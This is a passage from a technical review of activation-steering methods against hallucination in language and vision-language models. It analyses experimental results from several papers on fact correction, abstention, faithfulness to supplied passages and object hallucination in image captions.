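| Pythia-160M | 160M | 9% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 17% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 28% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 24% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 39% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
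| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 61% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

None of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected any wrong answers. "Confidence", a simple baseline computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, predicted errors better than the probe in the five largest models. However, the probe can be used before the model has written anything.

Zero corrections is a strong result if the edit affected the model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B got about 195 questions wrong, and with none of them corrected, a true correction rate above 1.5% would be unlikely. But Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, so the edit may have been too weak to test anything, or so strong that it turned most answers into nonsense. They also don't report a control with a random direction, which would show whether the fitted direction had any effect of its own.

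Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment with random sampling instead of always choosing the most likely word, and steering again corrected no wrong answers. This makes the zero harder to accept, because sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones. An exact zero could arise if the steered runs reused the same random draws and the edit changed almost nothing, or if something was wrong with the edit or the scoring.

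Even if the edit worked as intended, it was mild. Half of the 42 settings pushed towards hallucination, so only 21 could reasonably have helped. The largest shift was three standard deviations at one token, compared with ITI's 20 at every predicted token, although Zhu and Zhu's analysis implies that an edit at one token needs to be stronger than an edit at every token. The direction was also poor. At the last prompt token, where the researchers applied it, the probe's AUC was only 0.60 to 0.66 in the four largest models. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised AUC by about 1% at most.

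Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test edits at several positions or several layers, and that the lack of corrections could reflect a badly calibrated edit rather than a direction with no causal role. The paper is also inconsistent in places. The abstract lists the probe as 0.157 below confidence for Pythia-6.9B, but the AUCs in the table differ by 0.101. The limitations section describes steering at only one layer, while an earlier section reports a second layer, also with no corrections. None of this changes the count of corrections, but it is a reason to want a replication.

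### Sorting errors by what the model knows

Roy and colleagues pooled all wrong answers, although a fixed direction could only be expected to help when the model knows the correct one. Simhi and colleagues separated those cases from the ones where the model lacks the knowledge. They put three solved examples before each question and asked it six times, once choosing the most likely words and five times sampling with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six responses matched the reference, and as not knowing it if none did. Llama-3.1-8B got all six right on 66% of TriviaQA questions and none right on 31%, leaving about 3% in between.

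They then changed the prompts for questions each model had answered correctly six times out of six, and looked for errors. The new prompts included one solved example and an opening such as an instruction to be truthful, a persona, or an ordinary request for help. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". Such changes produced errors on 4–6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions.

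Simhi and colleagues used a steering method similar to ITI. They computed a separate difference of means for each kind of error and added five times that difference at 48 attention heads. The ranges below cover four prompt styles. The last column shows how many originally right answers stayed right after steering with the vector computed from errors the model made despite knowing the answer.

| Model | Dataset | Corrected, model had the knowledge | Corrected, model lacked it | Right answers that stayed right |
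|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 18–21% | 5–7% | 97–99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 13–17% | 5–7% | 95–98% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 14–19% | 6–7% | 97–98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 7–13% | 4–7% | 94–97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 11–19% | 2–5% | 93–96% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 13–23% | 4–6% | 96–99% |

In every model, dataset and prompt style, steering corrected more errors when the model had the knowledge than when it didn't, usually two to four times as many. This is the best evidence that a fixed direction can bring out stored facts. But steering still failed to correct at least three quarters of the errors where the model had the knowledge, even though the model had given the right answer six times to a slightly different prompt.

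The corrections among supposedly unknown facts could be lucky guesses, or the six-answer test may have missed some stored facts. Calderon and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible, and Simhi and colleagues accept that models can encode facts they consistently fail to generate. The difference between the two groups might also arise because an answer that flips when the prompt changes is unstable, so a push in any direction might sometimes flip it back. Comparing known with unknown facts can't rule this out, because a random push would also correct fewer unknown facts, which have no stored answer to restore.

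The percentages also make the edit look more useful than it would be in practice, because right answers far outnumber errors among known questions. Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Llama knows, it gets about 53 wrong and 947 right when given the truthfulness instruction. Steering all of them would fix 16.8% of the errors, or 9 answers, and spoil 4.5% of the right answers, or 43. By the same calculation, steering would spoil more answers than it fixes in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt style, all except Mistral on Natural Questions with the truthfulness instruction. The edit would therefore need some way to pick out the wrong answers.

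A stronger edit doesn't solve the problem. On a small validation set, doubling the strength at the attention heads corrected 29% of the errors Llama made despite knowing the answer, up from 13%, but the share of right answers that stayed right fell from 98% to 90%. Edits to the residual stream scored zero on everything, including the questions the model had originally answered correctly. Simhi and colleagues could tell that these edits had wrecked the output, rather than just failed to correct errors, only because they had also scored those questions.

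### Confident errors

An average correction rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Simhi and colleagues sort hallucinations into four categories by knowledge and certainty. They single out confident wrong answers given even though the model encodes the correct fact, which they call certainty misalignment. They measure certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its margin over the second most likely token, and how closely repeated answers agree in meaning. For each measure, they choose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

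Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9–43% of errors made despite knowledge were above the confidence threshold. The same questions produced confident errors under different prompts more often than chance would predict, so these errors don't look like random noise around the threshold. Further training to follow instructions seems to make models more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9.

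Methods that withhold an answer when the model seems unsure caught hallucinations well overall but did much worse on confident ones. Probes on the activations did better on those. The comparisons did not include steering, so it is unclear how many confident errors the edits above corrected. Bigelow and colleagues' model of steering suggests few, because in it a fixed vector overturns uncertain answers much more easily than confident ones.

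### Honesty under pressure

Fixed directions do better when a model can give the right answer but the prompt encourages it to say something else. The MASK benchmark tests this situation with more than 1,500 examples. A neutral prompt elicits the model's view of a proposition, and a second prompt gives the model a reason to state the opposite. The score depends on whether the two answers agree, so a model that gives the same false answer both times counts as honest.

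Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, fitted a direction at each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. They added all of these directions, with strengths that follow a bell curve peaking around the middle layers. Like ITI, this is still linear steering.

Spreading the edit across layers in a bell curve beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models, according to the main results, though the conclusion says it beat single-layer steering in only five. Honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, where single-layer steering had lowered it to 24.4%. In Mistral-7B, the bell curve raised honesty from 18.9% to 32.9%, but single-layer steering raised it to 40.7%. The bell curve also beat spreading the edit evenly or randomly across layers in two models tested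 at equal total strength. The researchers tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, which probably inflates the results a little.

MASK is an easier target for steering than TriviaQA. Its scoring starts from an answer the model has already given to a neutral prompt, so steering doesn't have to retrieve anything difficult. A single vector is also well suited to MASK because the model needs much the same change on every question, which is to report that answer instead of giving in to pressure to lie. When a model fails to recall that Oasis played the Boardwalk, there is no such pressure, and a more honest model would give the same wrong answer.

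### What would settle the disagreement

Steering generally worked better the closer the model already was to giving the right answer. It worked best on MASK, corrected a modest share of errors on facts that a model could state under another prompt, and did little for other errors, which include most of those on TriviaQA. By Simhi and colleagues' test, about nine in ten of Llama's wrong answers were on questions it never got right, excluding the few mixed cases.

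Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain why steering fixed no wrong answers in Roy and colleagues' experiment. If Simhi and colleagues' correction rates and Llama's mix of errors applied to Qwen, steering should still fix about 6% of its wrong answers, or roughly 12 of 195. The edit itself most likely explains the difference, since it was a single push along a weak direction and may have barely changed the output.

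A decisive experiment would run both kinds of edit on the same models and questions. Researchers would first sort the questions into those the model gets right, those it gets wrong despite knowing the answer, and those it never gets right, and record the model's confidence in each error. They would fit one direction on separate questions and apply it at increasing strengths, first at only the last prompt token and then at every token. At each strength, they would count how many answers changed, how many errors were corrected, and how many right answers became wrong. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) uses much of this design for plus and minus signs in mathematics. It fixes the direction before testing, varies the strength, includes control layers and a random direction, and scores right and wrong answers separately.

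Huang also recommends comparing against random directions of equal size, and using paraphrases and matched statements with reversed labels to check that a direction doesn't just track wording. If steering retrieves stored facts, the fitted direction should correct more errors than random ones when the model knows the fact, and help very little when it doesn't. If random directions do equally well, the corrections come from disturbing answers that were already unstable.

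## Can a fixed direction make a model admit that it does not know?

A fixed direction is better suited to producing "I don't know" than to correcting an answer. When a model lacks the fact, the best reply is almost the same for every question. Chat models have already learned to give that reply, so the direction doesn't have to retrieve anything.

A fixed direction should make a model admit ignorance only when it lacks the relevant fact. A vector that made the model decline every question would eliminate hallucination but also make the model useless. Experiments show that fixed directions are good at controlling how often a model abstains, but much worse at making it abstain only on questions it can't answer.

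### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Some evidence that models separate what they know from what they don't comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a long list of numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

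h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of nonzero aⱼ. The hope is that each direction will come to stand for one recognisable property, or feature, without anyone having to label examples of it. A feature "fires" when its aⱼ is above zero. Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of dⱼ to h, which is ordinary linear steering.

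Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that fired on one group but rarely on the other, across all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one such feature fires on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another on the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

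These features are imperfect detectors. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature fired on 53% in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name feature fired on 6%, 22% and 13%.

The features also affect whether the models refuse to answer. The researchers asked the chat versions 100 questions about unknown names, adding a feature's direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The added vector was about twice as large as the activation. Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Effects were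 weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals.

Adding the unknown-name feature also made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Certain attention heads in later layers copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. This may therefore block recall of the fact as well as encourage a refusal.

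Stronger steering doesn't always produce a firmer refusal. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin" without steering and declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and at 1,100 it linked a similar name to baseball.

### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, or group of connected features, is on by default and makes the model state that it has too little information. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and Claude answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't trigger that suppression, so Claude declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer"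 features, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. Claude may recognise a name but know nothing else about the person, and the familiarity then turns off the refusal. A direction for unfamiliar names is a poor target in such cases, because the name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether the model knows the particular fact requested, which is what matters here. The best one in an older Gemma chat model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, well above chance but far from reliable.

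Interventions can also make a model decline to answer. Claude wrongly named the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an author of a well-known paper, and strongly suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made it decline instead. But a useful edit is harder to achieve than a fabrication, because it must restore refusals only where facts are missing, while a fabricated answer can name any sport. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

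### One vector for every question

Adding the same vector for every question tends to make a model abstain more often, whether or not it knows the answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-of-means vector from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Adding this vector to the residual stream of Qwen3-4B in some middle layers raised abstention on questions about both fictional and real names, while random vectors had no effect.

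Vectors fitted on questions from unrelated datasets had consistently smaller effects than those fitted on questions with matched wording, probably because they also captured differences in topic and style. This may help explain why Galeone and colleagues got the opposite result in Gemma 2-2B-it, where adding a difference of means between real and invented entities made the model refuse less.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tested models on questions paired with passages, some of which did not contain the answer. With one direction added at a strength of 2, models abstained almost indiscriminately, on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. With the same direction subtracted, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

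Bigelow and colleagues model steering as a vector that shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by a fixed amount, and their model predicts this pattern. If a language model abstains 40% of the time on a question it can't answer and 2% of the time on one it can, a fixed vector would have the following effects.

| Shift in log-odds of abstaining | Unknown question | Known question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
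| 0 | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| 2 | 83% | 13% | 70 points |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 24 points |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

A moderate shift helps here because the model was already more likely to abstain on the unknown question. A large shift makes it abstain on nearly everything. The vector never changes which question the model is more likely to abstain on, so it can help a model that abstains too rarely overall, but not one that doesn't distinguish the two questions.

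An experiment on a larger model found that steering was only slightly selective. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, each with four answers and an option to abstain. They built a confidence vector from 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. As steering pushed the model towards confidence, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

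Per 100 questions, the less confident setting gives about 20 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and the more confident setting gives about 50 right and 43 wrong. The less confident setting therefore avoids 29 wrong answers but loses 30 right ones. Withholding answers at random would have kept accuracy among the remaining answers at 53.7%, so the steered model did only a little better than random withholding. The risk of a general bias towards refusal is also why *Dr. No* (2026), a steering method for models that take images as well as text, includes a version that adjusts the steering strength to the input.

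### CASAL: opposite shifts for known and unknown questions

Abstention becomes more selective when the shift depends on whether the model knows the answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, train this dependence into the model's weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question. Label the question "known" if at least seven are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest.
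2. Record the activation at the last token of each question, at one layer, and average it within each group. Subtracting the known average from the unknown average gives a vector v. The opposite subtraction gives −v.
3. Compute a target for each question. In the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, which used layer 16, the target is h + 4v for an unknown question and h − 4v for a known one.
4. Train part of that layer's feed-forward network to produce the targets, minimising the squared distance from them. Then put the trained weights back into the model.

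A model trained with CASAL needs no steering vector when it runs. With 640 training examples, CASAL reduced hallucination at least as much as standard fine-tuning methods did with 12,800.

CASAL is quite different from adding one vector because it shifts unknown and known activations in opposite directions. Before training, the average unknown activation differs from the average known one by v. If the layer reaches its targets, the unknown average moves by 4v and the known average by −4v, so they end up 9v apart. Adding 4v to every activation would still leave them v apart.

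The known and unknown labels are available only during training. After that, the layer must produce the right shift from its input alone, so it has in effect learned a gate that selects the shift for each question. CASAL is therefore evidence that moving activations along a single line can control abstention if the direction of movement depends on the question, but it doesn't show that adding the same vector for every question works.

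Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. They report a reduction of about 30–40% across several short-answer benchmarks, but individual results vary more than that:

- On TriviaQA, a model trained on the Wikipedia questions and tested on the web questions went from 50.7% to 32.4%.
- On PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as a film's director or a person's birthplace, the rate on a held-out group fell from 74.4% to 23.4%.
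- On questions about photographs of food, CASAL lowered the rate of a vision-language model from 72.4% to 33.3%.

These are drops of 18, 51 and 39 percentage points.

The next table covers known questions. Each cell gives the share of replies the researchers counted as refusals, then the share they counted as right. The comparison methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example replies; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. EntityQA contains questions about players, films, cities and songs.

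| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.2% / 91.1% | 7.9% / 95.8% | 8.9% / 88.6% |
| SFT | 20.3% / 82.9% | 10.0% / 92.5% | 11.1% / 85.8% |
| DPO | 21.8% / 90.3% | 14.4% / 95.3% | 17.7% / 89.8% |
| GRPO | 17.5% / 85.8% | 17.8% / 91.7% | 16.7% / 85.5% |
| CASAL | 19.9% / 85.1% | 7.3% / 95.3% | 6.8% / 89.9% |

CASAL barely affected accuracy on known questions in TriviaQA and EntityQA, but accuracy on PopQA fell by six points. Scores on general tests hardly changed. On MMLU, for example, the model scored 68.0% both with and without CASAL.

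Some pairs of refusal and accuracy rates in the table add up to more than 100%, because some replies counted as both refusals and right answers. On PopQA, at least 9% of the original model's replies must have done so. This is possible because the scoring searches the whole reply for the correct answer and for stock phrases such as "difficult to" or "do not have". Phrase matching also affects the hallucination rate. One reply after training counts as an abstention because it contains "I do not have information" on Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, although it then suggests a French royal and gives dates for his life. The reply "I am unable to verify who Father Jean Bernard is" would count as a hallucination because it contains none of the published phrases.

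It is also unclear how much CASAL reduces hallucination on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Training on TriviaQA reportedly cut the model's hallucination rate on EntityQA from 50.7% to 11.7%, with accuracy on known questions almost unchanged at 95.8%. But the hallucination rate and accuracy given for the model before CASAL training are identical to those given elsewhere for TriviaQA's web questions, and the table above puts its EntityQA accuracy at 88.6%. The starting figures may therefore have come from the wrong dataset.

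### CASAL compared with a fixed vector

An appendix to the CASAL paper compares the method with CAA, which adds its vector while the model runs. Both methods reduced hallucination to similar levels on unknown questions, and both worked best in layers 10 to 20. CAA did worse on known questions, where its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30 as Yang and colleagues moved the edit to later layers.

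It is unclear why accuracy fell. According to the appendix text, CAA's refusals on known questions rose significantly in later layers, which would mean the model had started to decline questions it could answer. But according to the graph caption, refusal rates were low for both methods at all layers, at about 10–15%. If the caption is right, most of the lost answers became wrong or garbled replies rather than refusals.

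The drop to 10% also exaggerates the practical difference, because nobody would choose layer 30 when the middle layers reduce hallucination most. A fairer comparison would use each method's best layer and strength, match their hallucination rates on unknown questions, and then compare accuracy on known ones. The appendix gives no numbers for CAA's accuracy in the middle layers.

Persona vectors are fixed directions for character traits, including a tendency to hallucinate. Yang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 work on them as further evidence that steering a model while it runs can damage its abilities. Anthropic also used the vectors during fine-tuning to keep a model from acquiring unwanted traits. Like any other fixed vector, the hallucination vector contains no information about which facts the model is missing.

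### Trading wrong answers for silence

Steering along a fixed direction does not give a model more knowledge. It can only replace wrong answers with abstentions, and coverage can show whether the model abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

Yang and colleagues report separate rates for known and unknown questions, and how many questions of each kind there were for Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding mixed cases, about 73% of the TriviaQA web questions and 26% of the PopQA questions were known to the model, and the rest were unknown. The estimates below apply CASAL's held-out results to 1,000 questions in those proportions.

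| | Coverage | Unknown questions answered | Known questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original | 81% | 135 | 703 |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 73% | 86 | 661 |
| PopQA, original | 76% | 547 | 241 |
| PopQA, CASAL | 39% | 172 | 223 |

The coverage figures are probably a little low, because some correct answers also counted as refusals. The TriviaQA results come from training on one part of the dataset and testing on another, which reduced accuracy by more than the earlier table indicates.

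On PopQA, the tradeoff is very good. The model answers 375 fewer questions whose answers it doesn't know and loses only 18 right answers. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left about 122 right answers instead of 223.

On TriviaQA, the model answers 49 fewer unknown questions with this method but loses 42 right answers. Random withholding would have been much worse, losing 66 right answers and preventing only 13 answers to unknown questions. But because the original model could already answer most of the questions correctly, even a fairly selective method loses nearly one right answer for each likely error it prevents.

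Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If nearly all the answers to unknown questions are wrong, CASAL is worth using on TriviaQA only when a wrong answer does at least 86% as much harm as a right answer does good, while on PopQA the threshold is about 5%. CASAL could therefore clearly improve a system that gets many obscure questions but be a poor choice for one whose users mostly ask about things the model knows.

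## Can steering keep a model to the document or image it was given?

Steering can make a model rely more on a document or image in its input. This is easier than making it recall a fact, because the input already contains the correct information, either as text or as vectors computed from the image. A fixed vector only has to give the input more influence over what the model writes, rather than supply the information or retrieve it from the model's weights.

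### Memory against a passage

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, fitted a direction that moves a model between its own memory and a supplied passage. They asked four chat models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", first alone and then after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly after the false statement. The direction is a difference of means at the last prompt token:

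v = mean activation (question alone) − mean activation (passage and question)

The edit adds αv at that token in one layer. A positive α pushes the model towards answering from memory, and a negative α pushes it towards answering from the passage. The main test was NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with passages in which a different name has replaced the correct answer.

| Model | Gave the answer from memory (steered towards memory) | Gave the passage's answer (steered towards the passage) |
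|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Steering shifted all four models both ways, while a control direction from randomly split examples had almost no effect. An earlier method, from *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), also steers both ways using sparse-autoencoder features, and it did about as well in Lou and colleagues' comparison.

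The passages in NQ-Swap are false by design, so the last column shows models becoming more faithful to the passage and less truthful. The same would happen with an outdated passage, such as a 2021 article that calls Elizabeth II the British monarch, if the model would otherwise have answered "Charles III".

The effect of such an edit on accuracy depends on how often the passage is right when it conflicts with the model's memory. Suppose the edit switches the model from its remembered answer to the passage's answer in 20 of 100 conflicts, and exactly one of the two answers is right each time. If the passage is right in 80% of conflicts, the edit should correct about 16 answers and make 4 wrong, but if the passage is right in only 30%, it should correct about 6 and make 14 wrong.

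Lou and colleagues also applied the direction to tasks with retrieved documents. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82% on RGB, where the documents are deliberately false and the model earns credit for following them. On CRAG, which uses ordinary search results that may be long, stale or only partly relevant, the four models gained only 1 to 2.5 points. Steering towards the passage also caused errors when the passage didn't conflict with the model's own knowledge. On questions that the unsteered model always got right, accuracy fell to between 86% and 92%, depending on the dataset.

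Many models already rely too much on supplied information. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong result from a software tool after the models had answered the question correctly from memory. Four chat models kept their correct answer in only 7–17% of cases. When memory was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86–93% of cases. Steering these models further towards the source would therefore gain little, and steering them towards memory would lose some of the tool's correct answers.

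The model needs a way to tell which source is right, and a fixed vector doesn't provide one. Fine-tuning on examples of both kinds of conflict sometimes helped. It raised Llama's rate of keeping correct answers from 17% to 32%, with almost no loss when the tool was right. In Mistral, it raised the rate from 11% to 53%, but the model then followed correct tool results only 58% of the time, down from 86%.

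### CHAIR and POPE

With images, there is less doubt about which source the model should follow, because a caption is supposed to describe the picture. A vision-language model converts the picture into vectors and processes them along with the text, but it may still mention a chair that isn't in the picture because living rooms usually have chairs. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* reports that words grounded in the image gradually become less favoured as the model writes, which suggests that the visual information loses influence.

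Most steering studies measure invented objects with CHAIR, which compares captions with human annotations of the objects in each photograph. It has two versions:

- CHAIR_S is the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.
- CHAIR_I is the share of all object mentions that refer to an object not in the image.

If a model writes ten captions that each mention five objects, and two of the captions contain one invented object each, CHAIR_S is 20% and CHAIR_I is 4%. Studies often also report recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

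POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Half the questions are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from objects common in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The last setting, called adversarial, is the hardest. Neither POPE nor CHAIR covers every error. For example, a caption whose only mistake is the colour of a boat still gets a perfect CHAIR score.

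### Activation Steering Decoding

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, had a model describe 1,000 photographs and marked each sentence that mentioned an absent object. At every layer, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation of tokens in those sentences from the mean of the other tokens. Adding this vector directly raised POPE accuracy by at most 1.8 points on COCO, the photograph collection used to fit the vector. Strong steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 3.5 points on two other collections.

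Their full method runs the model twice for each new token, once with a multiple of v added and once with a multiple subtracted. It then combines the scores for each possible next word:

final score = (1 + α) × score with v added − α × score with v subtracted

Suppose "couch" scores 5.1 with v added and 4.9 with v subtracted, while "table" scores 4.8 and 5.4. With α = 1, the final scores are 5.3 for "couch" and 4.2 for "table". The lead of "couch" over "table" grows from 0.3 to 1.1, so the method can use a smaller edit to the activations, which does less damage.

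On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, the method lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 40.0% and CHAIR_I from 14.7% to 11.3%, while recall fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. POPE accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.0% on COCO and by 6 to 7 points on the other two collections. The 88.0% is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best result from a search over steering strengths on the same test. The second run increased computing time by 12–19%.

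### REVIS: removing language habits from the direction

*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTI, a simpler method that adds fixed vectors at every layer. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With captions limited to 64 tokens, VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 14% to 9%, but the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual problem-solving, fell from 70.2 to 56.4. With a 512-token limit, VTI raised CHAIR_S from 31% to 35%.

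Wu and colleagues blame entanglement, meaning that a direction fitted for one property also contains others. They fed the model prewritten captions, with and without the image, and computed two vectors from the activations at the final token:

v_raw = mean (true caption, with image) − mean (true caption, no image)

v_prior = mean (false caption, no image) − mean (refusal, no image)

The first vector is meant to capture what the image contributes, and the second to capture guessing from language habits alone. In deep layers the two pointed in similar directions, so adding v_raw also encouraged guessing. At a strength of about 0.7, CHAIR fell to zero because the model produced endless repetition or empty captions.

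REVIS removes the part of v_raw that lies along v_prior:

v_vis = v_raw − [(v_raw · v_prior) / ‖v_prior‖²] v_prior

For example, if v_raw is (3, 4) and v_prior is (2, 0), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 × (2, 0) leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to v_prior. The new vector could be used at much higher strengths. But it is shorter than v_raw, so the same α makes a smaller change. A fair comparison of stability would use edits of equal size.

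The method adds v_vis at one layer, and only when the current activation points too far from v_vis's direction. This condition made little difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But without it, LLaVA-1.5 repeated itself endlessly, and a related model, LLaVA-NeXT, had a CHAIR_S of 34%, worse than the 30% it had without steering.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% → 25% | 8.1% → 8.2% |
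| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% → 30% | 15.8% → 14.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30% → 26% | 7.5% → 6.3% |

MM-Vet rose slightly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 70.2 to 72.2, so REVIS avoided the damage that VTI caused. The evidence that it reduced hallucination in that model is weaker. CHAIR_I, the share of object mentions that are invented, didn't fall. Every CHAIR_S score is a whole percentage, which suggests a sample of about 100 captions, so the improvement in CHAIR_S may amount to six captions. Slightly weaker and stronger edits gave CHAIR_S scores of 29% and 30%. The drop in LLaVA-1.5 is too large to attribute to a few captions, but CHAIR_I fell much less than CHAIR_S, as would happen if the steered captions mentioned fewer objects.

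REVIS also raised POPE accuracy, but in the opposite way from Activation Steering Decoding. Half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, so we can calculate from the published scores how often each model wrongly said "yes". The table shows averages across the three question settings. The figures in the first row are approximate and come from COCO images.

| Method and model | Accuracy | Present objects recognised | Absent objects reported as present |
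|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Steering Decoding, LLaVA-1.5 | 85% → 88% | 92% → 87% | 21% → 11% |
| REVIS, LLaVA-1.5 | 86% → 87% | 78% → 83% | 7% → 10% |
| REVIS, LLaVA-NeXT | 88% → 89% | 81% → 84% | 4% → 6% |
| REVIS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88% → 90% | 80% → 86% | 3% → 6% |

Activation Steering Decoding made the model answer "yes" less often, so it reported half as many absent objects but missed more real ones. REVIS had the opposite effect. Models answered "yes" more often, missing fewer real objects but reporting more absent ones. Their accuracy improved, but they hallucinated more under the narrow definition.

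### Shorter captions

A model can improve its CHAIR score by writing less, much as it can improve its score by abstaining when abstentions count as successes. A shorter caption gives it fewer chances to invent something. The risk also grows as a caption gets longer, and Su and colleagues found a sharp rise at around 80 tokens, so cutting off the end of a caption removes the part most likely to contain errors.

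Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, varied the strength of two steering methods. As they strengthened VTI, CHAIR_S fell and captions became steadily shorter. To find out why, they gave the steered and unsteered models the same text and compared the score of the token that ends the caption with the score of the highest-scoring alternative. VTI narrowed the gap throughout, making the model more likely to stop early.

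The other method, Nullu, removes a set of hallucination-related directions. It kept captions at about their original length but shifted the choice of words, with rare words becoming more frequent and common ones less dominant. Hallucination scores therefore moved together with length in one method and vocabulary in the other. (Steering has side effects in text-only models too.)

Zhang and colleagues' own method, MESA, tries to find a direction that leaves these habits alone. Earlier methods compared activations for an original image with those for a randomly damaged one, but damage to an image changes more than the tendency to hallucinate. MESA instead trains a small network to alter the image's vectors, with two goals:

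1. The model's predictions should resemble those it makes when the image is blurred, masked, scrambled or missing.
2. Apart from the few most likely words, predictions should stay close to those for the intact image.

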